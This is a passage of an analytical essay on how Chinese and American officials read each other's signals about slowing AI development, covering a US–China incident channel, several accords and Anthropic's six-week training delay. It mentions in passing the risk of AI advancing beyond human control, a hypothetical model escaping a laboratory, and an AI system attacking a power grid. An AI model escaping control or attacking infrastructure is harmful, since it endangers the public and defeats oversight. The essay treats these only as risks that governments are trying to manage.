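The July letter is a rough comparison, since its signatories wanted international pacing of AI development and did not ask for chip controls. A Chinese news report the next day, ifeng's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), described the request neutrally. It said the employees wanted a multinational effort and repeated their warning that AI might advance faster than humans could control it. It did not mention hegemony or the Cold War.

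One report is weak evidence, and the July letter differed from the essay in other ways. The employees asked for tools, whereas Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. They did not say, as he did, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Many of them worked for rival companies, while Amodei spoke for one company that was about to sell shares. Any of these differences could explain a calmer response.

Several Chinese objections would have applied even without the chip demand. Li's worry about American testing standards applies to any joint slowdown. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the industry analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Dropping the demand would probably have softened the official replies by weakening the claim of hegemony, but it would probably not have convinced Ma.

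The experts whom Qi interviewed went further and said that calling for a slowdown and refusing one both came from the wish to contain China. If a call for restraint makes that motive more likely, a refusal should make it less likely. Someone who counts both as proof of the motive cannot learn anything about it from which one the United States chooses. The experts could reply that the United States would have kept its lead either way. This is a fair objection to Amodei's version of a slowdown, since he promised that pacing would preserve the lead, but it would not apply to a slowdown that put the lead at risk.

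Amodei could have linked the two halves of his plan by having Washington offer to hold chip controls at their existing level as long as China accepted verified limits, and to tighten them only if China refused. Goldstein and Salib's later proposal uses the threat of restrictions in a similar way. China would still have started behind, but it could have gained something by agreeing. In Amodei's version, it would face the chip controls whether it agreed or not.

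Removing the demand might have reduced his support in Washington, where politicians worried mainly about losing to China. But they did not support a slowdown even with the demand in place.

### Washington declines to slow down

Trump rejected a slowdown and dismissed those warning about AI as "very negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would give China the advantage and that companies could regulate themselves. According to Qi, Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they built but also stressed the need to stay ahead.

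Trump openly gave the AI lead as his reason and said the dangers would not materialise, so the US government was not using safety as a cover in these statements. The commerce ministry's complaint about hegemony therefore described his position better than Amodei's. If the ministry made a mistake, it was treating the two men as a single sender. Stan reported that a Chinese researcher, Liu Shaoshan, had offered a reason for doing so, arguing that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as decisive for national security.

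On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later said the accord promoted steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord could make the companies safer if they keep to it, but a government determined to win the race would have signed it just as readily.

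### Talks that continued anyway

While Chinese ministries were denouncing the essay, officials from both countries were preparing to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit. On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a November dialogue on AI, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also extended a trade truce by two months and discussed rare earths, coal and military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but some thought the working-level contacts could stop problems from escalating.

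Bessent described the AI talks in a speech on 10 November. The two countries expected to compare how they review advanced models before release and how they keep people responsible for oversight. Each government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident. He said the dialogue was meant to "guard against shared risks" but cautioned that the two countries' interests would not always align, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

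Five days later, news broke of a very different agreement, in which the United States and eight partners would identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026). Trump then met Xi in Shenzhen, where they made their pledge about human involvement in military AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. The new American chip rule took effect during the regional summit that had brought Trump to the city.

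None of these agreements made either leading state give up an AI capability. Some of them could become costlier.

| Agreement | Cost to the senders so far | What would make it a stronger signal |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with six companies | Nothing that anyone can enforce | A law that made the audits compulsory |
| US–China incident channel | Little until a government uses it | A prompt warning about an embarrassing failure at home |
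| US–China dialogue on AI | Officials' time and some information | Letting the other side observe a safety test |
| Pledge on military AI | Nothing that the other side can check | An agreed way to check it |
| Nine-government accord | Possibly some business with China | Matching safety limits on the members' own laboratories |

The incident channel has the most potential as a costly signal. If an American model escaped from a laboratory, warning Beijing would reveal a failure and perhaps some of what the model could do. A state that cared only about its lead would be tempted to stay silent. The first honest warning would therefore be better evidence of a safety motive than the agreement to create the channel.

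China also sent a signal that its neighbours might doubt. Its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, saying they aimed to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly. That aim is close to the American argument that Beijing calls a cover for hegemony. A sceptic in Jakarta or Nairobi could ask whether Chinese companies face a matching limit at home, as the WTO panel asked about rare earths.

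### Cooperation without trust

Two governments that distrust each other completely can still want a hotline in case an AI system attacks a power grid, so the talks are not evidence that Beijing had come to believe American motives were sincere. Trade also gave both leaders a reason to make the summit look successful.

Suppose an observer thinks Beijing had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to the channel if it was persuaded of American sincerity, and a 70 per cent chance if it was not. If the observer initially saw a 20 per cent chance that Beijing was persuaded, news of the agreement should raise that to only 22 per cent.

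The public denunciations are weak evidence too. Beijing loses nothing by accusing Washington of hegemony and may bargain better for it, so Chinese officials could make the accusation whether or not they privately shared some of Amodei's fears. Their willingness to talk shows that distrust had not blocked low-stakes, reciprocal measures that either side could abandon. This fits Takei's finding that people may want to deal with a government whose promises they doubt. But willingness to talk is weak evidence of whether China would accept a cap or inspections, because cheating on those could endanger the other side's security.

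### A six-week delay

Anthropic answered part of its critics' complaint on 30 November. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help make future models more capable.

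In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay at Anthropic. Sacks had put the American lead at six to nine months, so 2 to 3 days is about 1 per cent of it.

Even if the delay improved safety only a little, it may have been costly for Anthropic, which might lose customers to a competitor with a newer model. Investors did not seem worried, though. The company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a December post by Parekh. One morning's trading in a volatile stock proves little, but the rise fits a prediction by the Chinese analyst Zhang Xiaorong, who told the Global Times in September that talk of slowing down could help Anthropic present weaker revenue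 growth as responsible leadership. So a company that cared only about its share price might also have announced the delay.

The 14-day wait would do more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise completely inadequate.

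Like Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, these steps do not bind the US government. It would be more accurate to give the company, rather than Washington, both the blame for the September essay and the credit for the November delay. A Chinese official who treated the essay as American policy would, to be consistent, also have to give Washington some credit for the delay.

Amodei has also proposed a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. If Congress passed it, the signal would come from the government, and the sacrifice would be much larger. A delay of 126 days would use up roughly half to 70 per cent of the lead that Sacks described, if China kept up its pace. A government that wanted only to stay ahead would be unlikely to accept that.

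A slowdown in the United States would be less of a sacrifice than it appears, because it would also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. Lifland would go much further and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American development would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.
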